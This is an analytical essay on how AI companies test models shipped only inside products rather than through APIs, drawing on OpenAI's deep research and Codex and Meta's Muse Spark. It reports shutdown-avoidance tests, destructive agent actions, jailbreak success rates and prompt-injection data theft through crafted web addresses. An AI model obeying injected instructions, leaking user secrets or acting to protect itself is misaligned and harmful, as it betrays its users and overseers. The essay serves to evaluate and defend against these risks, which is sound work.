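# Safety testing of AI models shipped only inside a product

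## Models, products and APIs: what is released and what is tested

A company can release a new language model inside its own application, as OpenAI does with the chatbot ChatGPT and Meta with its assistant, Meta AI. It can also offer the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside developers write programs that send the model their own instructions and connect it to their own tools. Many models are released both ways. Sometimes a company makes a product-only release, shipping the model only inside its own product and opening an API weeks or months later, or never.

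The large AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and resistance to abuse before release. They publish at least part of the results, usually in a document called a system card, safety report or evaluation report. Some of these tests cover the model and others cover the product around it. The two are easy to confuse, partly because companies often give the model and the product the same name. For example, "deep research" is the name of both a ChatGPT feature and the model inside it.

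### What a product adds to a model

Training produces the bare model, a very large set of numbers used to compute output text from input text. The model cannot search the web or run a program until someone connects it to software that can, and it keeps no record of who is making a request. It may well refuse some requests, because developers train refusal into the model itself.

Some safeguards, or measures against misuse, are built into the model itself. Others surround it, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans. When Meta announced its model Muse Spark in April 2026, it credited the model's refusals to both kinds, naming data filtering and safety training alongside "system-level guardrails". A company can change these guardrails quickly without changing the model.

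OpenAI's deep research shows how much a product can add to a model. It browses the web for minutes and writes a report with citations, and it first ran on an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, tuned for browsing. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model's code runs in a sealed-off environment with no internet connection. The model may not visit or make up arbitrary web addresses, so a malicious page cannot easily get it to leak a user's secret key in a link. A blocklist helps protect personal data, and a second model summarises the first one's reasoning. OpenAI also monitors for abuse, and it judged that low usage limits helped make the product a poor tool for mass persuasion. A product can also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

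A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, splits up its task and feeds the results back to it. A new scaffold can change a model enough to require new testing. When Meta extended Muse Spark so that several agents could work on one problem, it wrote a separate safety report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*. An affordance is anything an interface lets the user or the model do, such as run code, browse, or set the system prompt. Much of the difference between a product and an API is in their affordances.

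### One request, by product and by API

OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for outside developers, describes how ChatGPT handled research requests, such as a request for a report on the heat pump market in Poland. After the user typed a question, an intermediate model (OpenAI gives GPT-4.1 as an example) asked about goals and preferences, then rewrote the question and the answers as a longer, more detailed prompt. Only this prompt went to the research model. The user therefore controlled the question, the answers and any files they uploaded, while OpenAI controlled the final wording and the tools.

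According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company opened two deep research models to outside developers in June 2025. It later scheduled both for shutdown in July 2026. The API omitted the clarifying and rewriting steps, so the developer's prompt went straight to the research model. The developer had to choose at least one source for the model to search: the web, up to two stores of the developer's own files, or an outside server that makes a private database searchable. The developer could also add a tool for running code and cap the number of tool calls. The API returned the report with a log of the searches, page visits and code runs behind it. Because a program sent the requests, it could send many variants of the same one, up to the usage limits.

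This freedom allows combinations that OpenAI's own product designers never chose. OpenAI gives the example of a sales assistant that reads customer records from a private server and also searches the web. An attacker publishes a page with invisible instructions for the model to include the customer's record in its next search. If the model follows them, the record leaks. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. OpenAI has its own defences, but it also tells outside developers to connect only servers they trust, review the log, and run the public and private parts of the research as separate requests.

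APIs can give outside developers different amounts of control. The deep research API, for example, did not support function calling, the usual way for developers to give a model their own tools, and it accepted only data servers built for searching and fetching documents. OpenAI directed developers who needed more to the ordinary o3 model.

### An API is not the bare model

A model offered through an API can still have safeguards around it, because the company that made it runs it on its own computers and sees the traffic. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT* describes extra automated checks that can delay or withhold an answer in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, classifiers that look for hazardous information have applied to API use since GPT-5. If traffic to its cybersecurity models looks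 suspicious, OpenAI may cut off the end user responsible, or the developer's whole organisation if it has not given each user an identifier.

Monitoring can differ even between two APIs to the same model. Some newer OpenAI models come with a system that looks for misconduct by the model itself while it works as an agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that this system covers requests through the Responses API but not the Chat Completions API, though other checks still apply there. The system can stop a conversation automatically only when the request preserves the conversation's context in certain ways. An API can also withhold settings and outputs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not let outside developers adjust the randomness of its answers or see the probabilities behind its choice of words.

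An API usually does remove the product's own layer. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 warns in a footnote that Meta tested rival models through their APIs, so the scores don't reflect any extra guardrails and system prompts in the rivals' web and phone apps. An outside developer has to rebuild that layer or go without it. This difference between APIs and products is becoming less clear, though. Since September 2026, OpenAI has offered an Agents API that comes with a ready-made Codex scaffold.

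### Three versions of one model

If "the model" can mean several things, a test result means little until the reader knows which of them the testers used. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's move to an API in July, is unusually explicit about this. Meta tested up to three configurations:

| Meta's name | Refusal training | System-level safeguards | Question it answers |
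|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful | No | No | What could the model do for someone if it did not refuse? |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Yes | No | How much resistance comes from the model itself? |
| Muse Spark 1.1 System | Yes | Yes | What does a user or an attacker meet in practice? |

Comparing rows isolates the effect of a layer. For example, in one set of multi-turn attacks on cybersecurity topics, 11.2% succeeded against the model alone and 6.9% against the full system, so the outer safeguards account for the difference.

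In most of Meta's report, "Muse Spark 1.1" means the model with its refusal training, but in the section on agentic hacking abilities it means the helpful-only version. By default, Meta ran capability tests on the helpful-only version and refusal and behaviour tests on the full system, but it made exceptions. For one prompt-injection test on coding agents, it left out the system-level defences so that any resistance had to come from the model. The helpful-only version, which Meta uses as an upper bound, is not always the strongest. On a test of situational awareness, it averaged 45.8%, compared with 55.1% for the ordinary version.

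One drawback of testing the full system is that it keeps changing. Meta cautioned in April that its results for Meta AI held only for the time around launch, because the software behind the assistant may change often. For deep research in 2025, OpenAI used a simpler split between a "pre-mitigation" model, which lacked the final safety training, and the "post-mitigation" model that it launched. It added that scores in production might vary with the system prompt and other settings.

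### Three kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. In a typical one, the capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and find a hidden string of text. The hard part is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. If testers put too little effort into this, the score will be too low. When Meta varied how much text Muse Spark 1.1 could produce per attempt at one set of these challenges, the model's success rate ranged from about 35% at the tightest limit to 93% at the loosest. OpenAI called its test results for deep research "a lower bound for potential capabilities" because other prompts, longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out more.

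Safeguard tests measure whether protections hold when someone tries to get past them. The attacker may be a user who tries a jailbreak, which is input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, or a third party who plants a prompt injection. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output or action. In one such test, Meta paired 80 requests for help with hacking, most of them disguised as everyday professional questions, with system-level instructions that it had optimised to break earlier versions of the model. Users of Meta AI had nowhere to enter such instructions, but the API has a field for them, the "developer prompt", which Meta describes as a new line of attack that arrived with the API. Testers also count false refusals, because a system that refused every request would get a perfect safeguard score.

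The remaining kind of test looks for harmful behaviour that nobody requested and no attacker provoked. In the Agentic Misalignment evaluation, the model plays an agent that faces replacement or shutdown, and testers count how often it takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goal. These tendencies are called propensities, as distinct from capabilities. The distinction matters in practice because a model may be able to deceive its overseers but almost never do so, or may try often and fail. Propensities also depend on circumstances. A model that only answers questions in a chat window has few chances to sabotage anything, whatever its inclinations, while one with access to a company's email and file system has many.

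### Limits on how, and limits on who

The phrase "limited release" can mean that a company limits how people reach a model, as in a product-only release, or that it limits who may reach one. OpenAI offers its biology model GPT-6 Rosalind only to organisations it has approved for internal research. It requires separate approval for Daybreak Red, which gives defenders models trained for tasks such as testing whether a software flaw is exploitable. The few approved users get these models through an API, which allows far more freedom than a chat window.

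Muse Spark was instead open to a broad public but offered few affordances. Meta launched it on 8 April 2026, the day Kahn (2026) published *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, and served it to users of Meta AI "without an API". A company can limit both users and affordances, as OpenAI did when it first released deep research in ChatGPT only to Pro subscribers. But the two limits affect testing differently. Vetting users reduces the number of likely attackers but leaves each approved user with most of the model's affordances, while a fixed product removes some of the tools attackers could use, provided its limits hold, without reducing the number of attackers.

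### The question and the three main cases

When a company releases a model only inside its own product, can its safety tests cover less than an API release would need, without missing risks that matter? Three cases supply most of the evidence:

- OpenAI's deep research appeared in ChatGPT in February 2025 and reached outside developers, as two API models, that June.
- OpenAI's Codex models are built for its coding agent, and some came to the API only after their launch in Codex, among them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.
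- Meta's Muse Spark ran in Meta AI from April 2026, and its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, came with an API and a new round of tests in July.

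## The argument that a fixed product needs less testing

Testing a model for an API takes more work than testing it for one product, because testers have to guess which combinations of instructions, tools and scaffolds might be dangerous in the hands of outside developers, and try them. Most of these combinations never come up in a product. Meta, for example, had little obvious reason to test how Muse Spark behaved under a malicious system prompt until it planned an API.

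It is a short step from there to a general argument. A company that ships a model only inside its own product can skip the tests that concern what API users could do, and run them later if it opens an API. OpenAI has used parts of this reasoning for deep research and for Codex. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Serious misuse needs things the product withholds: large volume, automation, the user's own instructions or the user's own tools.
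2. Users cannot get round those limits.
3. The product gives the model no ability that ordinary tests miss.
4. Safety measured on the bare model holds in the product.
5. The product stays as it was when the company tested it.

Each premise rules out a way the argument could fail. Even if serious misuse requires the freedom an API gives, a user might get that freedom by jailbreaking the product or by writing a program that operates the website. The product's own tools, such as live web search, might make the model better at something dangerous than it was in the tests. A model that refuses reliably when tested on its own might refuse less often with a long system prompt and forty web pages in its input. And if the company adds a feature a month after launch, the tests were run on a different version of the product from the one people are using.

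A premise can be true for spam but false for bioweapons. The company can then postpone the spam tests but has to run the bioweapons tests. The next four sections cover premises 2 to 5 in turn, and the rest of this one covers premise 1. If premise 1 is false, an attacker doesn't need to get around the product's limits.

### Deep research and mass persuasion

OpenAI came closest to stating premise 1 in February 2025, when it published its safety tests for deep research. At the time, its internal rules covered four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could release a model only if it rated each risk medium or lower after safety measures.

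OpenAI ran three persuasion tests on deep research. In ChangeMyView, it replied to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and human graders compared its replies with those written by people. Deep research scored between the 80th and 90th percentile of human writers, as did the other models in the comparison. In MakeMePay, it played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, and obtained 36% of the possible payments. In MakeMeSay, it had to trick GPT-4o into saying a codeword. It succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 62% for o3-mini, another OpenAI model.

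OpenAI rated the persuasion risk medium but gave a reason to think the practical danger was limited. Deep research used a lot of computing power, was slow and had low usage limits, so anyone running a mass persuasion campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. Of these features, only the usage limits belong to the product. The heavy computing use and the slowness come from the way the model works, and would remain if it were offered through an API. When OpenAI opened deep research models to developers that June, it charged by use, with web searches starting at $10 per thousand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. The persuasion section of the card does not mention an API, so it should not be read as OpenAI's explanation for the missing API.

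The usage limits are easy to put a price on. By 25 February 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog, the $20 ChatGPT plan came with 10 deep research queries a month and the $200 plan with 120. Someone who wanted 10,000 reports within a month would have needed the following:

| Plan | Queries a month | Cost per report | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, $20 | 10 | $2.00 | 1,000 | $20,000 |
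| Pro, $200 | 120 | $1.67 | 84 | $16,800 |

The time each report takes hardly limits how many a Pro user can run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), a research task takes tens of minutes. At half an hour each, a Pro user's 120 monthly queries would take 60 hours, so the user would reach the query limit long before running out of time.

A government or a well-funded campaign could also afford the subscriptions, but using so many accounts would risk detection. OpenAI was monitoring for persuasion risks and investigating suspected influence operations, and it could notice eighty-four paying customers all asking for political material in the same style. The quota probably does deter mass output, but mostly because it forces an attacker to use many accounts that OpenAI is monitoring. Without that monitoring, the quota would add only a modest cost.

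The estimate of 10,000 reports may also overstate how much protection the quota provides. The quota limits the number of reports, but a propaganda campaign may not need many. It could take one well-researched report and have a cheap model cut it into hundreds of short posts, which would need only a handful of deep research queries.

The best support for OpenAI's conclusion is the ChangeMyView result. If all the models in the comparison argue about equally well, a propagandist gains little from using the slowest one. But this reason doesn't depend on the product being fixed, and it would apply equally if OpenAI had opened an API on the first day.

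The argument also applies only to campaigns that depend on quantity. A letter to one official that draws on everything the official has published takes a single report, and deep research is well suited to producing it. OpenAI's tests didn't measure this kind of persuasion. The company acknowledged that real persuasion risk also depends on how someone personalises content, distributes it and presents it over time. It also said that the influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. It was reconsidering its whole approach to persuasion.

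### When one answer is enough

Premise 1 fails most obviously in biology. OpenAI found that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and it thought its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Someone trying to do this doesn't need 10,000 reports. OpenAI's test questions are based on five stages of creating a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and the cheapest subscription would have allowed enough reports in a month to cover each stage twice.

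The model's refusals protected the public here. A version with neither the final safety training nor browsing scored above 20% on each of the five stages. The launched version reliably refused and scored zero on the physical steps. OpenAI ran the refusal tests, but a tester who had skipped them because the product was slow and capped would have left this protection untested.

Deep research is good at collecting scattered facts, so it can also help a user harm one person, for example by assembling a file on an ex-wife. On 55 handwritten prompts about personal data, the launched version scored 0.96 for following OpenAI's privacy policy, and a version without restrictions scored 0.69. An outside tester also used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a record of promoting violence. Neither kind of request requires automation, private tools or a special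 system prompt.

A quota can still help against a single dangerous answer if the attacker needs many attempts to get it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, a user has about a 10% chance with 10 attempts and a 70% chance with 120, and is practically certain to succeed with 10,000. When p is 0.1%, the chance is about 1% with 10 attempts and 11% with 120. But when p is 30%, 10 attempts already give a 97% chance, so even a quota of 10 is nearly useless.

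A quota helps most when the safeguards are already strong, and nobody can know whether they are without testing them. Assuming that attempts are independent also overstates the quota's benefit, because attackers learn from failures. Once one attacker finds a jailbreak that works, others can copy it and start with a much higher chance of success on each attempt.

Retries matter in practice, though. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, spent about ten hours attacking that model's safeguards by hand and produced a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different requests. Given up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests. OpenAI gave no figure for a single try, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the retries. A cap of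 10 messages would hamper an attack like this, but people use a coding agent all day, and a cap that low would make it useless.

### Codex first, the API later

Hacking seems to support premise 1 better than biology does. A serious attack on a company's network takes many steps over days or weeks, and an attacker who can automate those steps can target many companies at once.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December 2025 to paying ChatGPT users, in every version of the Codex coding agent. It said in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) that it was working towards safely enabling access for API users "in the coming weeks". OpenAI described the model as stronger at cybersecurity than anything it had released before, which raised the risk that attackers would benefit along with defenders. The model did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's rules call for special safeguards, but the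 company was planning as though each new model might. It also intended to learn from the first release before widening access.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, again in Codex first, and this time rated it High in cybersecurity. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real attacks.

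OpenAI was not sure that GPT-5.3-Codex met this definition. It was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main tests: professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, a set of real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. It improved most on the simulated networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But OpenAI considers passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. The model also solved none of the harder multi-stage scenarios from the security company Irregular. OpenAI applied the High rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule out the ability.

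OpenAI gave less explanation for the delay of the API. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) contains one sentence about it, which says the company was working to enable access safely and soon. Goldman (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, gave the reason that full API access would allow people to automate the model at scale. This is a short statement of premise 1, in Goldman's words rather than OpenAI's.

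OpenAI's analysis of the threat fits this reading fairly well. OpenAI distinguished ordinary computer crime, such as phishing, from sustained campaigns with custom tools, and concluded that it should judge the most serious risk by the whole campaign rather than by any single action. If that's right, volume and persistence matter, and withholding them would help.

OpenAI may have had a second reason for the delay, which has more to do with identifying users than with restraining the model. Each Codex user logs in, and OpenAI keeps a running record of risky behaviour for each account. It can warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. One API account may serve a million users, and OpenAI planned to let customers attach an identifier for each of them when the API launched. This reason is an inference from the card, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention it. But it would explain why an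 API needed extra preparation even if it gave attackers no new technical powers.

### What a Codex user can already do

Premise 1 also requires that the product withhold what a campaign needs, and Codex withholds rather little. By default, the agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no network access, and edits files only in the current project. But users can allow access to chosen sites or the whole internet, and can approve commands that run outside the sandbox. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no network access, and let users turn it on after they asked for the choice.

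The product can also come with automation built in. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it used the command-line version of Codex, with web search on and a setting that skips approvals and the sandbox. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the agent when it gave up early. The model succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on evading detection. These figures don't reflect the monitoring and account bans that a real attacker would face, but they show that a hacking agent can run for a long time inside Codex without anyone building a scaffold for it.

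A custom scaffold might still improve performance. Irregular ran GPT-5.2-thinking, an older and more general model, in its own scaffold. The model scored 100%, 80% and 53% on the same three categories, as well as or better than the newer model in Codex. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

A real discovery supports the same conclusion as Irregular's tests. In December 2025, Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the company Privy, was studying a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. He worked with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the command-line version of Codex, along with other coding agents. According to OpenAI, he first asked the model to analyse the fix directly, then tried a larger volume of prompts, and both approaches failed. He then used his expertise to direct the agent, having it set up a test copy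 of the software, reason about where an attacker might get in, and bombard the software with malformed inputs. Within a week this led to previously unknown vulnerabilities, which he reported to React's developers. A criminal with the same skill could have kept them secret. This is one case, and OpenAI chose it to advertise the model's use to defenders, but the first attempts didn't fail for lack of bulk access or an API.

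Premise 1 does not address harm that occurs without an attacker. A coding agent told to "clean the folder" may delete a month of the user's work. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they ran into changes the user had made, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Such accidents happen in ordinary use, so releasing a model only inside a product does not reduce the need to test for them.

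The product's purpose did affect how OpenAI treated one group of tests. It published results from tests for forbidden content in ordinary conversation, where GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Thinking, but said these tests did not reflect the real risk of a model built for coding. That seems reasonable while people use the model only in a coding tool. An API customer could use the same model in a chatbot, and the conversational results would then matter much more.

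### Limiting customers instead of interfaces

On the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also started a programme that sorts users by identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an everyday request to find vulnerabilities in the user's code. The request may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from a thief who has stolen the code. Because both use the same words, a filter that checks only the request will either obstruct the programmer or help the thief.

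Under the programme, logged-in users started with monitored access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. Those who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep them, and OpenAI could route suspicious requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. Approved users could do work such as authorised penetration tests and malware analysis. Researchers who needed still more permissive models had a separate invitation-only scheme. OpenAI acknowledged that a malicious applicant might pass the vetting, that its identity-checking contractor might make mistakes, and that banned users might return under new names.

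Later releases were much narrower. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI objected to this kind of government process as a long-term default and expected to widen access within weeks. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But the company acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined the model with other tools.

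Vetting customers doesn't remove the risk from unsuitable tools, since an approved customer with good intentions can still connect a model to one. A company that limits its customers can release a model that refuses less, but it has no grounds for skipping tests with unfamiliar tools and scaffolds. A company that ships a model only inside a fixed product may be able to postpone some tests of outside tools, but the model's refusals have to hold up against any subscriber.

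Google has used both approaches. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching vulnerabilities, would go only to governments and trusted partners, and only through its CodeMender product. At the end of September, Google limited Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that wider access would begin with paying API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, so Google's own app would not get the model before the API.

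## Whether the product's limits hold: jailbreaks, injected instructions and unofficial access

Premise 2 is that users cannot get around the product's limits. Some limits are refusals and filters, which restrict what the model will output. Others come from the application, which has its own system prompt and tools and is designed for a person typing. Testers and hobbyists have got past both kinds at least some of the time, with very different amounts of effort. For Codex, the weakest limit has been the restriction of access to OpenAI's own software, although it sounds the firmest.

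### Jailbreaks typed into a chat window

Anyone who can type into a chat product can try to jailbreak it. When OpenAI had outside testers attack deep research, they got past some of its refusals with role-play, euphemisms, deliberate misspellings and simple codes such as Morse, all of which any subscriber can type.

OpenAI also tested deep research on StrongREJECT, an academic test built from known jailbreaks, and measured how often the model avoided unsafe content. It did better than GPT-4o and worse than o1, two of OpenAI's general-purpose models. Separately, testers asked several models, all with web browsing on, for risky advice such as help with planning an attack. They judged deep research the safer model in 59% of its comparisons with GPT-4o and 45% of those with o3-mini. The model was not unusually hard to jailbreak, and there was no reason to expect that putting it inside a slow,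 capped product would make it so.

In July 2025, OpenAI combined deep research with Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in ChatGPT agent. As a precaution, it treated the product as High risk in biology and chemistry, which required it to show that its safeguards were sufficient. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked a pre-release version through the product's web interface, with roughly the access a subscriber would have. They made 179 submissions and considered 110 unsafe. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. In each of these cases, OpenAI either fixed the gap before release or decided after review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many cases fell into each group.

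The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute could read OpenAI's policy text and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested the product for 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all. It concluded that ChatGPT agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the rest.

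OpenAI's published figures allow a rough estimate of how well the layers work together. On the biosafety testers' hardest prompts, the model itself responded safely 87.9% of the time. A fast classifier picked out 96% of conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a difficult test set. If the layers failed independently, the share of hard prompts that got through would be 0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838), or about 2.4%. They probably don't fail independently, because a disguise that makes a question look harmless to the model may also make it look harmless to the monitor. The monitor may catch a higher share of ordinary attempts, though, because OpenAI built its test set partly from jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed.

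Unskilled users seem to get much less out of the product. OpenAI quizzed people without a background in biology on making anthrax or the poison abrin. They answered one quiz using ordinary resources such as search engines and another using ChatGPT agent. On abrin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also had only an hour per quiz and were not given a jailbreak that an expert had already found.

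Human testers also had some success against Meta's product. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes about 149 hours of work by testers from the company HandshakeAI, who could consult other language models but used no automated attacks. They made 58 attempts on Meta AI, each a series of reworked prompts that took 1.6 hours on average. Nine attempts produced content that Meta agreed the system should have refused. Counting only the time spent on attempts, the testers needed about ten hours of expert work per jailbreak, which one determined person could manage.

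Meta then changed the system, and the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions. They rewrote their prompts and adapted their tactics, but only two attempts succeeded. The two success rates, 16% and 6%, come from different sets of attacks. Because every attack in the second set had once worked, the low rate is good evidence that the repairs did more than block particular wordings. It is weaker evidence about attacks that HandshakeAI had not thought of.

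### What Meta AI added to Muse Spark

If the product provides much of the protection, an attack should succeed less often against the product than against the bare model. Meta made this comparison with 600 requests for help with hacking, such as deploying ransomware or attacking critical infrastructure. It sent each request plainly and then in 22 disguises taken from public jailbreak templates. The total in the last row counts a request as successful if at least one disguise worked.

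| Form of the request | Muse Spark alone | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Encoded text | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Persona | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Injected context | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Several techniques combined | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Any disguise | 9.0% | 8.2% |

The difference in the last row amounts to about five requests out of 600. Meta's error ranges are 6.8% to 11.7% for the model and 6.0% to 10.4% for the product, so chance could easily account for it. Meta nevertheless took the result as confirmation that its "system defenses provide additional protection". But the clearest difference in the table is that the product complied with plain requests more often than the model did, and those error ranges don't overlap. These figures are for Meta AI's slower Thinking mode, and results vary by mode. In another run of plain requests with a different grader, the model alone complied with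 1.5%, Thinking mode with 2.2% and the quicker Instant mode with 0.2%.

Almost all the resistance to these particular templates therefore came from the model, and would have been there in an API as well. That weakens the argument for testing a product less. The outer safeguards may still be useful, however. The templates are old and public, and the model already stopped most of them, which left the product little to add. Meta also sent its attacks through an internal API built for testing, without the real product's misuse monitoring. The test therefore left out account bans and the inconvenience of working through a chat window, two of the main protections a fixed product offers.

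Differences were larger on other tests, in both directions. When a forbidden request called for a web search, Muse Spark on its own started the search 18.3% of the time and Meta AI 1.1%. On hacking tasks with tools such as a command line, Muse Spark complied 2.4% of the time and Meta AI 0.5%. The product did worse on Meta's own version of StrongREJECT, which puts 202 harmful requests through increasingly strong attacks. In the last stage, another AI model conducts the attack over up to five turns and learns from its failures. By the end, 44.6% of the requests had succeeded against Muse Spark on its own and 52.0% against Meta AI. On FORTRESS, which the company Scale AI ran independently, the average risk score was 20.3 for the model and 24.0 for the product.

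Meta traced most of the StrongREJECT gap to the product's system prompt, which made the model more likely to satisfy detailed requests. In some cases, attempts to follow both the product's requirements and the prompt's extra safety rules conflicted with the safety policy the model had learned in training. Meta rewrote the prompt before launch, lowering the StrongREJECT figure from 63% to 52%. Testing only the bare model, where the figure was 44.6%, would have missed the problem.

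Meta argued that the real risk was lower than these rates suggest, because automated jailbreaks are much harder to run through a monitored chat window. This is plausible for an AI attacker that launches many attempts in parallel. But Meta didn't measure how much harder it is, and a patient person can copy five turns of conversation between two windows by hand. Although there was no API, Meta still ran these tests as though attackers had one.

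### Instructions planted in what the model reads

A prompt injection attacker need not be a user of the product. Anyone can put instructions in a web page, so releasing a model only inside a product doesn't keep these attackers from reaching it if the product reads the web. For deep research, OpenAI was concerned that an injection might make the model give a wrong answer, such as recommending the wrong product to a shopper, or leak something the user had told it.

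OpenAI trained deep research to resist injected instructions and compared versions from before and after its mitigations. It tested them with text-only attacks and multimodal attacks, which also involve images.

| What the attack tried to make the model do | Text, before | Text, after | Multimodal, before | Multimodal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a word such as "hacked" | 4.04% | 0.00% | 9.38% | 0.00% |
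| Answer with a phrase such as "access granted" | 3.13% | 0.00% | 10.71% | 0.00% |
| Put a random location in the answer | 3.50% | 0.51% | 18.52% | 2.63% |
| Recommend or advertise a website | 3.05% | 0.00% | 5.41% | 0.00% |
| Do an unrelated translation | 1.51% | 0.00% | 13.51% | 0.00% |

In total, the text attacks went from 30 successes in 986 trials to one in 985, and the multimodal attacks from 18 in 161 to one in 181. This is a large improvement, but the zero success rates for some multimodal attacks are less reassuring because each comes from fewer than 40 trials. An attack that worked 8% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of failing 37 times in a row. OpenAI also expected some real attacks to be more advanced than the ones in its test. All five attacks tried to change what the model wrote, so the test didn't cover attempts to steal data.

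OpenAI relied partly on a restriction in the product to guard against data theft. A web address can carry extra text after the site's name, and the site's owner can read every address that visitors request. Suppose a user has pasted a secret key into a question about some code. A malicious page could contain instructions for the model to open an address on the attacker's site with the key added at the end. The attacker would then find the key in the site's records, even if no page existed at that address.

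Deep research's ban on arbitrary web addresses blocks this route. Even if the model follows the hidden instructions, it has no way to put the key into the request. This makes the restriction much more reliable than a refusal, because it works however persuasive the instructions are. A hijacked model can still write a false report, though, and OpenAI noted that an attacker might also get the user to make the request, which could happen if the user clicked a link in the report.

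This is the best evidence for premise 2 in any of the deep research tests, but it depends on the product's tools. ChatGPT agent has more tools than deep research, including a visual browser and access to the user's files on services such as Google Drive. When OpenAI tested the model without the product's other defences, it ignored irrelevant or malicious instructions in 99.5% of cases in the text browser and 95% in the visual one. It did much worse against attempts to extract data, resisting 78% when the information was already in the conversation and 67% when the agent would first have to fetch it. A version of the older Operator agent resisted 80% and 75% in the same two tests.

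OpenAI added restrictions around this weaker model. ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and it pauses on sensitive sites if the user stops watching. At launch OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and let the command line fetch only images and certain datasets. These restrictions may well stop most of the attacks that fool the model, but OpenAI published no success rate for the whole system and said it might revisit several of the restrictions.

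### Agents under attack from the public

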